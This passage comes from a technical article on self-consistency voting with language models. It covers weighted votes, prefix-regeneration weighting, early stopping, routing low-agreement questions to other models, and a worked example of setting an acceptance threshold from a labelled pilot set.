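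Yang and colleagues built a different gate that uses only the greedy answer's token probabilities and features of the question. It skipped between 45% and 99% of the votes while keeping about 98% of the vote's accuracy, although the lower bounds of the intervals were between 76% and 86%. A gate that skips 99% of votes is almost the same as greedy decoding, so its success is stronger evidence that the vote added little than that the gate works well.

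### Weighting the votes

Plain voting counts every chain equally. A weighted vote gives chain *i* a weight $w_i$ and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} w_i$$

Weighted voting can select a right answer that only a minority of chains reach, provided that right chains get larger weights than wrong chains *for the same question*.

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. Six used a single signal, such as token probability or length, and the seventh combined them. None of the 280 combinations of weighting, model and benchmark was significantly better than plain voting after a correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

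Weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the rest. Because the two votes differed so rarely, the tests had little power to detect a small benefit, but the average gain on the largest benchmark was only 0.15 points.

Alternatives to voting can make a difference mainly when the vote is close. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) pools chains from several models and merges their reasoning into a weighted graph instead of counting answers. When the vote was tied, this method was 8.6 points more accurate than voting (95% interval 0.4 to 16.9), but ties made up only 5% of cases. When the leading answer's margin was at least half the votes, the two methods almost never differed.

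A model's confidence in its final answer is a particularly weak basis for weighting votes. Bahuguna compared the probabilities of the option letter Qwen wrote and the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the modal answer, the median ratio was more than 700 million to one. Within a question, correct samples were no more likely than wrong ones to have a high ratio. The model seems to have settled on its answer by the time it writes the letter, so the letter's probability mostly reflects how well it fits the preceding reasoning.

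#### Regenerating the end of a chain

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (May 2026), Iwase and colleagues weight answers by cutting each reasoning chain after 75% of its tokens and having the model generate the rest again. If the answer stays the same, it gets a weight of 1. If it changes, the old and new answers each get a smaller weight, such as 1/8.

Suppose that six of ten chains for Henry's problem end in 40 and four end in 25, the right answer. After regeneration, three of the four chains that ended in 25 give the same answer again, but only two of the six that ended in 40 do. Every changed answer switches to the other value. Each unchanged chain adds 1 to its answer's total, and the five changed chains together add 5/8 to each total. So 25 wins by 3.625 to 2.625, although it loses the plain vote by 4 to 6.

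The condition for success is simple when there are only two possible answers. Let $r_C$ be the probability that a right answer returns and $r_W$ the probability that a wrong one does. A changed chain adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out, so with many chains the right answer wins if $p\,r_C > (1-p)\,r_W$, or

$$p > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

Plain voting requires p, the probability that a sampled answer is correct, to be above 0.5. For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science questions, right answers recurred 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%, which would lower the required p to about 0.25. For the smaller Nemotron2-9B, the rates were 45% and 37.5%, which would lower it only to 0.45. These rates are averages, so the thresholds are a rough guide for any one question.

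Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four benchmarks. The weighted vote typically needed fewer tokens than plain voting to get nearly all of the same benefit. The median reduction was 4.6-fold and the largest was 21-fold, counting the tokens in the regenerated text.

Final accuracy improved less. With five million tokens per problem on AIME 2025, one version of the weighting raised Ministral3-14B from 56.5% to 61.6% and GPT-OSS-120B from 90% to 93%, but Nemotron3-30B stayed at 96.7%. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of three points is about one problem. The published error bars cover random draws from a fixed pool of chains, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

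#### How the tests compare

The findings of Althoubi and of Iwase and colleagues are compatible. Althoubi's signals all came from finished chains, whereas regeneration produces new evidence about whether a partial chain leads reliably to its answer. Iwase and colleagues also found that several confidence signals read from finished chains were nearly useless on hard questions. They used pools of up to 128 chains on problems where single samples often failed, which gave weighting more chances to change the result than it would have with eight samples on easier benchmarks.

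Other studies are harder to reconcile with Althoubi's. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) weights chains by how the model's confidence changes as it writes. Across four models and four sets of 30 questions, this raised accuracy from 69.2% to 74.6%. The weighted vote was right in 29 of the 32 cases where only one of the two methods was. Changes in confidence over a chain may be more informative than the simpler signals, although the total counts each of the 120 questions four times, once per model.

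A learned rule can also do better if the developer has labelled examples. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rank candidate answers by their vote counts, length, closeness in meaning to the other answers, and the similarity of the reasoning behind them. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the ranking model needed 18 samples from Llama 3.1 8B to beat a plain vote over 99 samples. On MATH-500, it was about as good as the alternatives.

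The most common answer across samples can be wrong. When asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*, Llama named Stephen King in 47 of 99 samples and the correct author, Dean Koontz, in 42.

### Stopping early

If the first few samples all match, drawing dozens more is usually a waste. Adaptive-Consistency, a common stopping rule, estimates whether the leading answer will stay ahead. As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains it, the rule considers only the top two answers. If they have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, it gives the leader's true share of their combined votes, θ, the distribution

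$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(v_1 + 1,\; v_2 + 1)$$

and stops when the probability that θ is above 0.5 passes a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule would act as follows:

| Votes for the top two answers | Probability that the leader stays ahead | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.94 | continue |
| 4 and 0 | 0.97 | stop |
| 5 and 1 | 0.94 | continue |
| 6 and 1 | 0.96 | stop |
| 6 and 3 (Henry's problem) | 0.83 | continue |

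The stopping rule relies on agreement to predict the result of a longer vote, which is a much weaker assumption than relying on it to predict the correct answer. If a model always makes the same mistake, the rule stops after four samples and returns the wrong answer, but a vote over 50 samples would have returned the same answer.

Ding used the GPT-4.1 samples from his audit to simulate stopping once they reached a consensus. The average number of samples fell by 60%, from 50 to 19.8, while the vote's error rate stayed at 60.3%. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the reduction was 82%. Agreement could therefore show when more samples wouldn't help, even where it was a poor sign of correctness.

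Stopping rules save the most tokens when single samples are nearly as accurate as the vote. On AIME 2025 with Nemotron3-30B, Iwase and colleagues found that Adaptive-Consistency needed about a fifth of the tokens of plain voting, while their own method needed more than plain voting. On harder combinations of benchmark and model, the order was usually reversed.

Some rules can also abstain. In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose one that estimates the gap between the top two answers and abstains if the remaining samples are unlikely to settle which is ahead. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it drew 22.3% fewer samples than always drawing eight, but abstained on 18.8% of the questions. A stricter version has a proven limit on how often it gives an answer other than the modal one. The proof doesn't cover the version they tested here, and the strict version would need about 1,600 samples to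 certify a gap of 40 percentage points. They stress that the guarantee doesn't mean the modal answer is correct.

### Sending questions to another model

A routing system accepts an answer if the first model's samples agree and otherwise passes the question to a different model. This works only if the first model's samples tend to disagree when it is wrong and the second model does better on the questions it is passed.

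The second requirement failed in Ding's simulation. He routed GPQA questions with low agreement from GPT-4.1 nano to mini and then to GPT-4.1, the most self-consistent of the three:

| Policy | Vote correct |
|---|---|
| Always nano | 30% |
| Always mini | 40% |
| Always GPT-4.1 | 33% |
| Routing by agreement | 30–36% |
| Routing at random | 30–34% |
| Best model for each question, chosen with the answer key | 44% |

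Choosing which questions to pass to another model by agreement worked slightly better than chance. But many of those questions went to a model that was no better at answering them, and using mini for every question scored higher than any version of the routing.

*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) drew five samples from Microsoft's Phi-4 for each of 500 HotpotQA questions and routed the questions with low agreement to GPT-OSS. Routing every question with agreement below 0.8 raised accuracy to 55.2%, compared with 46.2% for a single near-greedy answer from Phi-4 and 48.2% for a vote over three samples.

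The benefit came mainly from the questions with the least agreement. A threshold of 0.4 sent 59 questions to GPT-OSS and gave an accuracy of 51.4%. Raising the threshold to 0.6 sent 90 more questions and gained 15 correct answers. Raising it to 0.8 sent another 78 but gained only four.

Routing by agreement also depends on recognising when two answers match. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) found that extra samples improved routing on MATH-500 but not on database queries or programs, which are hard to group by meaning.

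### Setting a threshold with a labelled pilot set

Published error rates for high-agreement answers range from about 1% to about 70%, so a threshold that is safe for one model and set of questions may be useless for another. Anyone who wants to accept answers automatically needs to test the threshold on their own questions. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give a method for limiting the error rate among accepted answers, which works with any confidence score. Here is how to apply it to agreement. **All the figures in this example are invented.**

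1. **Decide what to accept.** A company will tolerate errors in at most 10% of the answers that its system returns. Before seeing any results, it chooses five possible thresholds for A: 1.00, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0 (which accepts everything).
2. **Draw the samples.** It takes 500 questions at random from those its users ask, has experts answer them, and draws ten samples of each. The model version, prompt and temperature are the ones it will use in the finished system.
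3. **Compute A and grade the modal answer.** The modal answer is the one to grade because the system will return it.
4. **Plot accuracy against agreement.** The results are:

| A | Questions | Modal answer wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 220 | 6 | 97% |
| 0.80 to 0.99 | 80 | 6 | 93% |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | 50 | 7 | 86% |
| 0.40 to 0.59 | 70 | 21 | 70% |
| below 0.40 | 80 | 50 | 38% |

5. **Count the unanimous errors.** There are six, which is 7% of all 90 errors and 2.7% of the unanimous answers. No threshold on A can remove them. An expert should reread these six first, since some may be faults in the answer key.
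6. **Calculate an upper limit on the error rate for each threshold.** The observed rate may be low by luck. If *x* of *n* accepted answers are wrong, the upper limit *U* is the error rate at which *x* or fewer errors would be very unlikely:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{x} \binom{n}{j} U^j (1-U)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{K}$$

Here δ is the accepted risk that any of the limits is too low, and K is the number of thresholds. With δ = 0.05 and five thresholds, the right side is 0.01. Dividing by K is necessary because each additional threshold adds another chance that a limit is too low. A spreadsheet can calculate U with the function BETA.INV(0.99, x+1, n−x).

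| Accept if A is at least | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 220 | 6 | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.60 | 350 | 19 | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| 0.40 | 420 | 40 | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| 0 | 500 | 90 | 18.0% | 22.4% |

7. **Choose the lowest threshold whose upper limit is acceptable.** This is 0.60. A threshold of 0.40 looks acceptable from its observed error rate of 9.5%, but the true rate could well be above 10%.

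The system would answer 70% of questions, with an estimated error rate of 5.4% and an upper limit of 8.9%. It would withhold the other 150 answers, of which 79 were right. If the company plans to send those 150 questions to another model, it should test that model on them, because the model's accuracy on the full set may be much higher than on these questions.

No threshold would meet a 5% error target, even though unanimous answers were wrong only 2.7% of the time. A larger pilot set could change that, since 16 errors in 600 unanimous answers, almost the same rate, would give an upper limit of 4.6%.

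Anyone who uses Dong and Shinnou's published pseudocode should check how it handles multiple thresholds. Their proof requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and divides δ by its length, but the pseudocode takes its thresholds from the pilot data and leaves out the division. Their simpler formula for the upper limit, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is looser. It gives 13.5% for the threshold of 0.60, and all five thresholds in this example would fail under it.

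The limit applies to the average over questions like those in the pilot set. Errors may be much more common on one topic, particularly if the model has a misconception about it. The limit also holds only if the system computes A as the pilot did, so a system that stops sampling early needs a pilot with the same stopping rule. A new model version or temperature also requires a new pilot, since either could raise agreement without improving the answers.
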